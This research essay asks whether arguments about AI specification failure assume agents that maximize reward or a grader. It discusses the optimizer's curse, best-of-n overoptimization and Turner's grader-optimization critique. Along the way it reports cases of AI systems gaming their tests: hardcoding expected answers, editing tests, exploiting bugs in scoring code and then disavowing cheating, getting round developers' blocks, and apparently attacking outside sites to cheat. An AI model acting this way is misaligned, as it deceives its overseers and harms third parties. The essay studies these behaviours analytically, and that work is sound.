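# Whether specification failure arguments presuppose agents that maximize their reward or grader

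## What a specification failure argument claims, and what it assumes about the agent

Specification failure arguments in AI safety research conclude that an AI system built around an imperfect specification of what its designers want will tend to produce results that score well on the specification but that nobody wanted. The specification may be a written goal, a mathematical function or an automatic test. Critics reply that many of these arguments assume a system that surveys its options and picks whichever will score highest, and that training need not produce such a system.

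An everyday example comes from coding models, which developers train by running the programs they write against a set of tests and rewarding them when the tests pass. Some models have learned to write the expected answers into the program. If a test checks that a function returns 120 when given 5, the program returns 120 for 5 without computing anything. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) reports that the model occasionally did this and sometimes edited the tests to match its output. It typically added special cases only after several general solutions had failed the tests, and it often labelled them in a code comment. Anthropic traced the behaviour to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted according to a numerical score.

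The system card is consistent with two explanations of the special-casing. The model may have come to care about its score and written special cases because it worked out that they would secure it. Or special-casing may have appeared occasionally in its early attempts, passed more tests than the other attempts, and become more frequent through training, without the model thinking about reward at all. The comments that point human readers to the trick are not strong evidence against the first explanation, because a test suite ignores comments and a model that cared only about passing would have no reason to leave them out. Simple misunderstanding is a less likely explanation. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the research organisation METR, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code, yet when asked, disavowed cheating and showed that they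 knew users did not want it.

### The terms

A policy is the trained system's mapping from situations to actions. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write it as a function π that gives, for each state of the environment, a probability for each available action. A reward is the number that a training process uses to update the policy. Where an agent collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on over time, the value of a policy is the total it can expect,

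J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

in which γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A grader, or evaluator, is any procedure that scores outputs, plans or outcomes, such as a test suite, a neural network that predicts human ratings, or a person with a marking sheet. Its score becomes a reward only when a training process uses it to change the policy. A test suite used in training can keep grading programs after training ends, but its scores are then no longer rewards.

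A utility function also assigns numbers, but to outcomes, and the numbers express how strongly an agent prefers each outcome. When an action a could lead to several outcomes o, its expected utility is their utility weighted by probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o).

The argmax of a function is the option at which the function is highest, and an argmax planner chooses the plan with the highest score from all available plans. Suppose an agent gives utility 1 to all tests passing and 0 to anything else. It expects a general solution to pass all the tests with probability 0.6 and a hardcoded one with probability 0.99. The expected utilities are 0.6 and 0.99, so an argmax planner chooses the hardcoded solution.

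That calculation does not require the agent's utility function to be the same as the reward that trained it. Ordinary descriptions of reinforcement learning make this difference easy to miss. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising machine-learning results, describes the agent's objective as learning a policy that maximizes cumulative reward. This is a standard description of what the algorithm is for, but the claim that reward is also the finished policy's target, meaning whatever its own decision-making steers toward, is a hypothesis that needs evidence.

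### The argument in four premises

With these terms the general argument runs as follows.

1. The specification differs from what the designers want.
2. Something selects strongly for high scores on the specification.
3. Strong selection reaches cases where a high score and what the designers want come apart.
4. The results in those cases are harmful.

The classic versions of the argument emphasize different premises. The best-known illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) imagines a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips and which turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into facilities for making them. His later book *Superintelligence* calls such outcomes perverse instantiation. In an example from the book, described in the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 12*, people ask an AI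 to make them smile, and it acts on their facial muscles or neurochemistry. One objection is that such a clever machine would know what they meant. The reply is that it would, but its goal is still to produce the smile. That reply works only if the agent has adopted the specification as its own goal.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Russell (2014) emphasized premise 3. He argued that a system that optimizes some variables will often push the ones left out of its objective to extreme values, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". He also defends premise 1 in the fuller statement reproduced on the wiki of AI Impacts, a research project, arguing that human values are very difficult to pin down.

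Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is entirely about Premise 1. It opens with a wish for good health that has many detailed conditions, including a limit on illness of ten days in a row or fifteen in a year. The wish is still unsafe to make to a powerful genie. Yudkowsky's point was that human values contain a lot of information, so a designer would have to get a lot right when specifying the machine's goals. In a note he added later, he rejects the reading that a superintelligence would fail to understand those values.

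Premises 1 and 3 are easy to run together, but an incomplete specification can be harmless. Skalse and colleagues show this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Say that each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen, no change of plan that raises the reward can lower the true value. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot can switch from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (reward 0, true value 2) to cleaning the attic alone (reward 1, true value 1). They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable when two policies π and π′ exist such that

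J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Their main theorem shows that when the set of policies includes every stochastic policy (every way of mixing actions at random), a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This makes unhackable pairs look rare, but non-trivial ones do exist when the policies are restricted to any finite set.

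This strongly supports the claim that flawed specifications nearly always contain something to exploit. It supports the claim that anything will exploit it much more weakly, because hackability requires only that the bad pair of policies exists, and Skalse and colleagues call their definitions conservative. The strength of the selection also matters. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward first rose together, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. If selection stops early enough in such a case, premise 3 is false.

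Premise 4 depends on what the system can reach. A common example in this literature is a simulated boat that circles to collect power-ups instead of finishing its race, which hurts nobody. But in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models and benchmarks, and several other victims. They were apparently trying to cheat on the tests they had to complete, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

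### Who or what does the selecting

The dispute is over premise 2, because "something selects" does not specify what selects. On one reading, the agent does, by considering possible plans, predicting how each would score, and carrying out the best, as Bostrom's paperclip maker does. This requires a lot of the agent, which must have the specification or the score as its target and be able to foresee which plans do well by it. Critics mostly object to this reading, and the alignment researcher Alex Turner even calls the exploitation of graders an artefact of designing agents to aim at ratings.

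The training process, rather than the agent, may do the optimizing. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean that a search process, such as the gradual adjustment of a neural network, passes through a sequence of candidate policies and tends to move toward those with higher reward. They do not assume that the search finds the best policy, and they need no assumption about what any candidate is trying to do. The clearest example is an electronic circuit, which had no plans and no idea of a score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds designs by keeping and varying the high scorers, which was supposed to produce a circuit that keeps time. Instead, it produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

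Much the same seems true of many early cases in machine learning. In Rogero's account, simple algorithms found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident, and training then reinforced it. In a more recent case, OpenAI trained a model with a grader that was meant to encourage a nerdy persona but happened to score outputs higher when they mentioned mischievous creatures. Later models trained on such outputs repeatedly mentioned goblins and gremlins. It seems unlikely that they did so in order to get reward. The same process can also occur without reinforcement learning. Rogero describes an image classifier, a system that does no planning, whose specification was a set of correct labels. It learned to recognise pneumonia partly by recognising scans from hospitals with many pneumonia patients, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

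Finally, an operator may select outputs after training by drawing many and keeping the one that scores best. Suppose a model hardcodes in 2 percent of its attempts, and the task is so hard that all its other attempts fail at least one test. If the operator draws 100 independent programs, the probability that at least one is hardcoded is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent, and in that case the operator will keep a hardcoded program. This selection doesn't depend on the model's aims or on whether it is aware that its outputs are being compared.

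The central device in Yudkowsky's essay, the Outcome Pump, has no mind, although the essay is often read as a warning about scheming machines. A reader of the essay, quinesie, summarises the pump as resetting the universe repeatedly until the desired outcome occurs. All the danger comes from searching broadly and stopping when an inadequate test is met. Yudkowsky's larger argument does concern what an AI wants, but this example shows that a badly specified wish can cause harm even if the machine wants nothing.

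One system can be subject to all these kinds of selection at once. A coding model may have learned tricks in training, may reason at length about its options in a new task, and may be one of fifty copies from which the operator keeps the best answer. Trial-and-error training can strengthen only what a policy already does occasionally, and an operator can keep only answers that appear in the sample, but a planner with a good enough model of the world can find a course of action that nobody has ever tried.

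This matters for the extreme scenarios. *Superintelligence 12* lists the lack of a second try as a feature of Bostrom's "malignant" failures. Training cannot have already rewarded a policy for converting the Earth into paperclips, so anyone arguing that this could happen has to explain how a policy would come to do it the first time. The usual explanation is planning. Another possibility is that habits that were harmless in training become destructive in new surroundings, though it is harder to explain how such habits would cause a catastrophe that requires sustained, competent action.

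### Specification gaming and reward optimization

The same uncertainty about the agent appears in the field's vocabulary. Specification gaming means scoring well by a route the designers did not intend, whatever the system's motive. Reward optimization means acting in order to raise the reward signal for its own sake. Either can occur without the other. The radio circuit gamed its specification although it had no motives, and an agent that cares only about reward will follow the intended route when no other route is rewarded.

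Amodei and colleagues call both "reward hacking", and the name stuck. Their examples include a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and closes its eyes, another that is rewarded according to how much bleach it uses and pours bleach down the drain, and an agent that tampers with the sensor that counts its score, which is often called wireheading. Their explanation also moves from describing behaviour to attributing motives. They write that the learning system "would like to find any way it can" to exploit flaws in its reward, and that an agent that has found an easy way to get high reward will not be inclined to stop. Both remarks fit a reward optimizer. A policy with a trained habit of special-casing would also continue as long as the habit earned reward, but it would have no reason to look for a new flaw once the developers had fixed the old one.

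Later writers also distinguish gaming a reward from tampering with the mechanism that produces it. Anthropic treats them separately in an article on its tampering research. Skalse and colleagues find the boundary imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering whenever its effects show up in the state of the environment. In any case, the distinction concerns an agent's behaviour rather than its motive. A policy might overwrite a score file because similar edits had earned reward in training, while a true reward optimizer without access to the file would not overwrite it.

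How coding agents respond when developers close a loophole is more informative. Rogero reports that when the Qwen Team, a developer of language models, blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents tried to get round the block with other commands. Agents following a fixed habit would not do that. These agents were pursuing something flexibly, but it could have been reward, a passed test or a finished task. In a coding exercise with a flawed grader, an agent pursuing any of these could choose the same next command.

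## How choosing the highest-rated plan selects the evaluator's errors

Any procedure that picks the highest-rated option tends to pick one whose rating is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and studied it in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of each alternative and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The effect can occur even when the evaluator is unbiased and nobody is trying to exploit it.

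Suppose option i has a true value μᵢ and the evaluator rates it at μᵢ + εᵢ, where the error εᵢ averages zero. Each option's rating is then right on average, but choosing the highest-rated option favors options with positive errors. The winner's rating is always at least as high as the rating of the truly best option, which on average equals the best true value. The winner's true value cannot exceed that best value, so the winner's rating is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The average difference between the two is the expected disappointment.

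An example from Smith and Winkler, reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly zero and are rated with normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three ratings averages 0.85, which is also the expected disappointment. The overrating does no harm in this case, since every option is worth the same. When the true values differ, the errors determine the choice less often. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting a simulation error in their paper, put the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and at 0.07 when they are 3 apart. The chance of choosing the best option rises from one in three to 73 percent and then 98 percent, so the highest-rated option can be the best one even if it is overrated.

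### Correcting the ratings

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment of the estimates, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for how good options of this kind usually are, and treats each rating as noisy evidence. If true values and errors are both normally distributed and the errors average zero, the corrected estimate for an option rated r is

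m + (r − m) · s² / (s² + e²),

where m is the average true value, s² is the variance of the true values and e² is the variance of the errors. With equal variances and an average of 0, an option rated 4 has an expected true value of 2.

If the evaluator is equally unreliable about every option, this correction lowers the analyst's expectations without changing the choice. It can change the choice when some ratings are less reliable than others. For example, if true values have mean 0 and variance 1, a plan rated 4 with an error variance of 1 has a corrected estimate of 2, while a plan rated 5 with an error variance of 4 has a corrected estimate of 1, so the analyst should choose the plan rated 4. When the prior and the variances are correct, the corrected estimate is the average true value of options with that rating, and an analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate will not be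 disappointed on average.

The remedy fails when the prior or the variances are wrong for plans that the search can reach. Suppose the analyst believes that every error has a variance of 1, but for one plan in a thousand the variance is really 100. A search over ten plans has only about a 1 percent chance of including such a plan, so the correction works well. A search over a million plans includes about a thousand of them. The highest rating among that thousand will be about 33, while the highest among the other plans will be about 7. The analyst halves 33 and expects a true value of about 16, but the winner's true value averages only 0.3.

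An analyst can also estimate the prior from the ratings themselves. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Smith and Winkler's paper and another that appeared a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which does this. This approach would help with the million plans only if the analyst had thought to include a rare class of inaccurately rated plans in the model. Otherwise the estimate would mostly reflect ordinary plans.

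### When more search helps and when it stops helping

The harm from the curse depends on the errors. For example, suppose an argmax planner chooses among 1,000 plans, each with a true value and a rating error drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). A plan's rating is the sum of the two, so ratings have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the winning rating averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.58. True value and error have the same distribution, so each contributes half of that on average, about 2.29.

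The second case keeps the same true values but gives the errors a heavy tail, which makes extreme errors much more common. A convenient choice is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled so that its standard deviation is still 1. A normal error exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million plans, while one from this distribution does so about once in 600. The table gives averages for both cases.

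| Number of plans | Winner's rating, normal error | Winner's true value, normal error | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 0.06 |

With normal errors, half of the winning plan's rating is error no matter how many plans are considered, yet a planner that considers a million plans does about three times as well as one that considers ten. With heavy-tailed errors, considering more plans improves the choice at first, but considering still more reverses the improvement. At a million plans, the winning rating averages about 81, nearly all of it error, and the chosen plan is hardly better than one picked at random.

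The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains the difference by the most likely way to reach a very high total. Very large values of a normal variable are so rare that a high total usually combines a fairly large true value with a fairly large error. When the error is heavy-tailed, a high total is more likely to come from a single extreme error than from such a combination. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

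Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. They model optimization as keeping only plans whose rating V + X exceeds a threshold t, where V is the true value and X is an independent error. If X is heavy-tailed in a slightly strengthened sense and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, then

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞,

so extreme selection brings no benefit at all. If the tail of X falls off faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound instead.

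"Catastrophic" here means only that the selected plan is no better than average, and an average plan may be harmless. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves as an exercise the proof that, with independent errors, selection never does worse on average than a random choice. An argument that strong optimization leads to disaster therefore needs the evaluator's errors to depend on the plan, with bad plans overrated most.

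A reviewer of the essay objected that it is implausible to assume the error is independent of true value. Smiling faces usually indicate happy people, the reviewer pointed out, but not in a world with far more inanimate copies of people than real ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has a longer tail at some levels than at others, and the expected true value of the selected options falls without limit.

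Argmax alone doesn't produce these bad outcomes. Suppose a grader's rating of each available plan is off by at most δ. The winner's rating is at least as high as the best plan's rating, so the winner's true value is within 2δ of the best plan's. If δ is small, even a search over every possible plan is safe, and premise 3 of the general argument fails. Critics of argmax planning invoke the curse because they doubt that anyone can build a grader with a small δ for that many plans.

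Good average accuracy doesn't settle that doubt. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse a search that draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest rating. They measure the grader by ε², its mean squared error on ordinary candidates, and prove that in some cases the loss in true value grows roughly as √(N · ε²). A grader with that average error can be wrong by √(N · ε²) on a kind of candidate that turns up on average once in N draws, provided it is accurate on all the others. For example, if scores run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the grader could give full marks to a worthless candidate that turns up on average once in 10,000 draws. A search with 10,000 draws has a 63 percent chance of including it.

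### Best-of-n sampling

Developers build this search around language models when they use best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one that scores best. The grader is often a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

Like the hardcoded programs that an operator keeps from a large sample, the model need not be aiming at the score. Its parameters are the same whether n is 1 or 10,000, and it writes each answer independently, so if the chosen answer gets worse as n grows, selection must be the cause.

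The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used language models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges, and its "gold" score counted as the true value. Gao and colleagues used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then selected answers by the proxy score and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

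The proxy score kept rising with more selection, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

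R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and R is measured from the score of an unselected answer. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting point at d = α/β, where all the selection has been for nothing. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, gave better gold scores. The gold score also rose and fell when reinforcement learning replaced best-of-n, although along a different curve.

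Independent normal errors can't explain the downturn, since true value rises indefinitely with such errors in the worked example. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute part of the gap between the scores to noise, but attribute the downturn mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy might keep rewarding length long after it had stopped helping.

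Heavy-tailed errors are another possible cause, but the limited evidence is against them. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts looked mostly light-tailed. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but doesn't prove it, and Gao and colleagues used different reward models. Still, the errors in such systems probably cause harm because they depend on the features of the answer.

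The models writing the answers were very probably not exploiting the grader on purpose. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues sampled from models that had learned only from human demonstrations, with no reward. They also judged their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Their 6-billion-parameter model wrote better answers than their 1.2-billion-parameter model, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

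### Newer measurements

Later experiments have reproduced the rise and fall in other settings. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) sampled 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts from a model that likewise had not been trained with reinforcement learning. They scored the answers with small proxies trained on up to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels deliberately corrupted. In the runs that showed reward hacking, the true reward rose to a peak and then collapsed as n grew.

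They also prove that, under certain conditions, the true reward in best-of-n either moves in one direction as n increases or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Which of these happens depends on how the grader's errors relate to its scores, as in the worked example. Their abstract overstates the theorem by calling the rise and subsequent decline "inevitable".

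Another experiment by Khalaf and colleagues shows that best-of-n can often select a grader's errors even when the grader is wrong about only a few answers. They took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy agree perfectly with the true reward, except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. If the reversed region is the top 5 percent, a random answer falls into it 5 percent of the time, the best of 10 answers 40 percent of the time, and the best of 50 answers 92 percent of the time. From about 50 answers onward, a selection rule that sometimes passes over the top scorer earned about 10 percent more true reward than best-of-n.

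These experiments treat a larger reward model as the ground truth for a smaller one, so they miss any difference between the larger model's preferences and what people want. Mathematics problems avoid this weakness because their answers can be right or wrong. Huang and colleagues used best-of-n with a reward model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and found that accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on the same problems. Both papers propose selection rules that rely less on high scores, and accuracy did not decline in the same way under those rules.

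In 2026 the largest of the newer experiments asked how much a bigger set of human judgments would help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the setup of Gao and colleagues with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They begin with a theoretical limit. If true values are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, selection can improve the expected true value by at most

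σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Each comparison involves two answers, so M comparisons carry information about at most 2M of them. Once the search has used up that information, considering more answers cannot improve the choice.

Their measurements agree with the predicted dependence on M. As the number of comparisons grew from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score that best-of-n reached grew roughly in line with √(log M), although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Either way, the gains from more data shrink quickly. That 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) by only about 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences.

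Their proof also uses Smith and Winkler's remedy, Bayesian correction with a correct prior. It assumes an ideal grader that scores each answer at its expected true value given all the comparisons. The expected score of the chosen answer then equals its expected true value no matter how strongly the search optimizes, so the curse disappears. Real reward models aren't guaranteed to score answers this way.

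### Unit tests and verifier-guided search

This can also happen when the grader isn't a neural network. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied a coding system that samples programs from a model until one passes a set of unit tests. Suppose that 10 percent of the model's programs for a task are correct and 5 percent are wrong but pass. A third of the passing programs are then wrong, and drawing more samples doesn't change that ratio. On two standard coding benchmarks, Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models tended to produce more of these false positives, so no amount of resampling would let them match a sufficiently strong model's first attempt. When a false positive counts against the system, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

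Verifier-guided search applies the grader throughout a solution, whereas best-of-n applies it once, to finished answers. The model proposes several next steps, a learned verifier scores the partial solutions, and the search extends the highest-scoring ones. This resembles planning more closely, and it gives the verifier's mistakes more chances to affect the result, because the search may abandon a correct line of reasoning that gets a low score early on.

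*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares this method, using two kinds of verifier, with sampling many complete solutions. Guided search did better with small samples, but its advantage shrank as the samples grew. Giving the verifier more candidates to choose from did not help and sometimes lowered performance. These failures were worse on difficult problems and on problems unlike the training data, where developers would most want search to help.

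## Whether gaming disappears if the agent does not aim at ratings

In best-of-n sampling, the operator looks for high ratings and the model only supplies candidates. In 2022 Alex Turner and Garrett Baker examined agents that want high ratings and look for them themselves. They argued that such an agent will search for plans that fool its grader. In two follow-up essays, Turner argued that an agent with other motives would have no reason to do this, and that developers could therefore escape the worst of the optimizer's curse by building such an agent. Several researchers replied that the same failures would return in another form.

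### Agents that aim at a grader's output

Turner and Baker's running example is an AI that is supposed to make an enormous number of diamonds. One part of the system, the actor, proposes plans. Another part, the grader, predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. The designers train the actor to want the plans that the grader rates highest. If D(p) is the number of diamonds that plan p would really produce and G(p) is the grader's rating, the designers hope for a plan with a high D, while the actor is looking for

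argmax G(p), over all plans p.

Even if the designers succeed completely in giving the actor this motive, it cares about diamonds only because plans for making them sometimes get high ratings. If one plan describes an excellent diamond factory and another contains a passage that confuses the grader into returning a huge number, the actor prefers the second.

If an actor of this kind understands how the grader works, it can also find flaws by reasoning that are too rare to turn up in a random sample of plans.

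Turner calls this grader-optimization. In December 2022 he added a note saying that he meant agents that mainly or only optimize the grader's output. The term doesn't cover using grades to train an agent, which he doesn't object to. He also doesn't mean tampering with a physical grader. The grader could be a mathematical function, or the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan if he thought about it for a while.

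Turner and Baker noticed that simpler goals don't seem to make the problem easier. Yudkowsky's essay on wishes attributes the difficulty to the complexity of human values. If that were the main obstacle, a reliable grader for planting flowers or moving a single strawberry ought to be much easier to build than one for human values. Turner and Baker expect a superintelligent actor to fool all of these graders. They imagine a panel of enhanced humans who study each plan for 5,000 years before estimating how many diamonds it will yield. Among the vast number of possible plans, there is probably one that impairs the panel and makes it return an absurdly high figure. Asking the panel about flowers instead would not help, because the people on it could still be manipulated.

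Tic-tac-toe is also on their list, but it fits the argument badly. A short program can determine without error who has won from any board position. Grading becomes difficult when the grader has to predict events in the physical world, or infer them from evidence that the actor can influence. A simple goal helps if success can be checked exactly, but few goals in the physical world allow that.

Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, said that if he were on the panel, he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully upgrading himself and his AI helpers. If he still could not judge a plan safely, he would return an error code without looking at it. Turner replied that any function for grading plans gets hacked unless it is perfectly robust. This is too strong, since small errors do little harm, but Dai's panel would have to keep its errors small on every plan it agreed to read. Turner estimated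 a chance of about 95 percent that developers will fail to train a grader secure against an equally intelligent actor, and still 90 percent if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

Turner and Baker considered making the grader smarter whenever the actor becomes smarter, on the theory that judging a plan is easier than inventing one. They doubt that this holds when the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to defeat it. A reader suggested using many graders and favouring plans on which they agree. Turner answered that one part of the system would still be trying to trick the others, which violates alignment researchers' non-adversarial principle that designers should not build a computation that is trying to harm them and then rely on another to stop it.

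The critique applies to several serious proposals, including approval-directed agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly. The article that proposed them predicted a mild failure if the agent was smarter than the overseer expected, in which it could not use all of its intelligence to devise excellent plans. Turner predicts that a smart agent will find actions that the overseer badly overrates. He grants that there are far fewer single actions than long plans, and that with a small enough set of actions the problem should be "pretty tame". But if an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects the agent to find and exploit seriously misleading ones.

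### The two children

Turner and Baker explain the alternative with a parable. A mother wants her son, who has been getting into trouble at school, to take his education seriously, and she can choose his motives. She could make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, in which case Turner and Baker call him evaluation-child, or about working hard and behaving well, in which case they call him value-child.

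While the mother is smarter than her son, the two boys behave similarly. Then evaluation-child, who chooses plans by consulting a mental model of his mother, learns that she has a crush on his gym teacher. The model rates plans a little higher if they keep him near the teacher, so he puts a little less effort into his work. As he gets smarter, he begins to study the model. He might discover that it rates a plan at ten million, instead of the usual eight or nine, if the plan has him draw certain symbols on a blackboard and tilt his head at 63 degrees. Value-child has no reason to look for such a trick, because drawing the symbols is not hard work.

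Value-child does plan. In a longer version of the story, his friends are discussing a video game before class. He predicts that the conversation will leave him distracted in mathematics, looks for a way to prevent this, and makes an excuse to leave. He predicts consequences and compares options, but he never tries to find the plan he himself would rate highest.

Dai asked how to make a child care about working hard. Turner said that he did not know how to do it perfectly, but that it must be possible because people with such motives exist. He guessed that sweets and praise at the right moments would help. The existence of such people shows that minds like value-child's are possible, but it is little evidence of how often training would produce one. As Turner pointed out, the parable assumes that the mother gives each child the motive she intended. Evaluation-child still goes wrong, while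 value-child does roughly what she hoped.

### Gaming as an artefact of design

A reader of the first essay asked how exploiting a grader differs from specification gaming. Turner replied that specification gaming, "as currently known", is an artefact of certain design patterns that motivate an agent to optimize an objective over all possible plans or states of the world.

The recorded cases contradict the claim that gaming disappears if the agent does not aim at ratings. Neither the timekeeping circuit that turned out to be a radio nor the classifier that recognised hospitals aimed at ratings. Best-of-n sampling also picks outputs that the grader wrongly rates highly, even though the models that produce them probably don't aim at ratings either. A reply defending the same essay to another reader called misspecified goals and reward hacking "orthogonal" to the essay's argument, which is hard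 to reconcile with the claim about artefacts. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that an agent will deliberately search for its grader's errors, as an end in itself, only if it aims at the grader's output.

Turner also accepted limits on the claim about argmax planning. Someone objected that a designer could give a score of 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 to every other plan. An argmax planner would then do exactly that. Turner agreed that a list of approved plans leaves nothing for the planner to fool. He restated his view to say that nobody knows how to design an argmax agent that chooses among real-world plans and picks one that does what its designers wanted but that they could not have specified themselves.

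The exception has limited use, since people who can list the acceptable plans have little need for a machine to find one. Mathematics is an intermediate case, because a proof checker can reliably accept a proof that no human would have found. Turner's restriction to plans in the real world excludes such cases.

He then applied the critique to a common division of alignment into outer alignment, which means specifying a good objective, and inner alignment, which means getting the agent to pursue it. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he called robust grading unnecessary, unnatural and extremely hard. He considers every approach that aims an agent at a robust grading scheme doomed, but does not object equally to everything researchers have called outer and inner alignment.

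### Values that need not be exact

Turner's third essay argues that a designer who can't write a grader that is safe to maximize might still be able to instil a safe value, because values work differently from graders. He uses "value", or "shard", to mean an influence on decisions that is active only in some situations.

Valuing candy, for example, might consist of thousands of small influences. One makes a person reach for candy in view, another makes them plan to get some when hungry and low on sugar, and a third makes them salivate at the word "candy". If the third disappeared, the person would still value candy. Similarly, two students can both care about school even if one is slightly keener on grades and the other on learning. The function that an argmax planner maximizes has much less room for error, because a single wildly overrated plan is enough to ruin the result.

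In Turner's picture, candy influences help make the agent's choices, and no other part of the agent tries to activate them as strongly as possible. A search for the input that activated them most strongly would probably find something bizarre rather than a life with plenty of candy.

Turner adds that a reflective agent, one that can think about its own thinking, has a reason to avoid thoughts that would mislead it. An AI that wants diamonds can predict that a simulated malign superintelligence would persuade it of something false, leaving it with few diamonds, so it works on better methods of synthesis instead. He gives the example of a man who is kind everywhere except in one vacation home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows this, he can stay away from the house and try to get rid of the tendency. To produce an AI that values diamonds, Turner proposes rewarding a pretrained model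 when it collects them, though he says this story has real open questions.

Value-child can still make serious mistakes. A correspondent known as tailcalled imagined him reading popular neuroscience, concluding that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, asking a friend to operate, and dying. Turner agreed that this could happen and that value-child would be overestimating how good the plan was. He claimed only that value-child does not look for such errors.

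Turner also concedes that one influence within an agent may feed misleading inputs to another. For example, a desire for luxury goods might lead the agent to consider buying a golden laptop and to focus on how the purchase stimulates the economy, because this appeals to its altruism. Part of the agent is then searching for inputs that fool an evaluator, even though the agent is not a grader-optimizer. Turner expects the problem to disappear once the agent is smart enough for its values to reach some internal agreement, but he does not demonstrate that they would.

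A commenter added that agents with graders can tolerate missing pieces too. A grader that compares each plan with a billion stored patterns and takes a weighted average would hardly change if a few patterns disappeared. This is correct, but it doesn't make the grader safe against a search for its worst error.

### Pictures of diamonds

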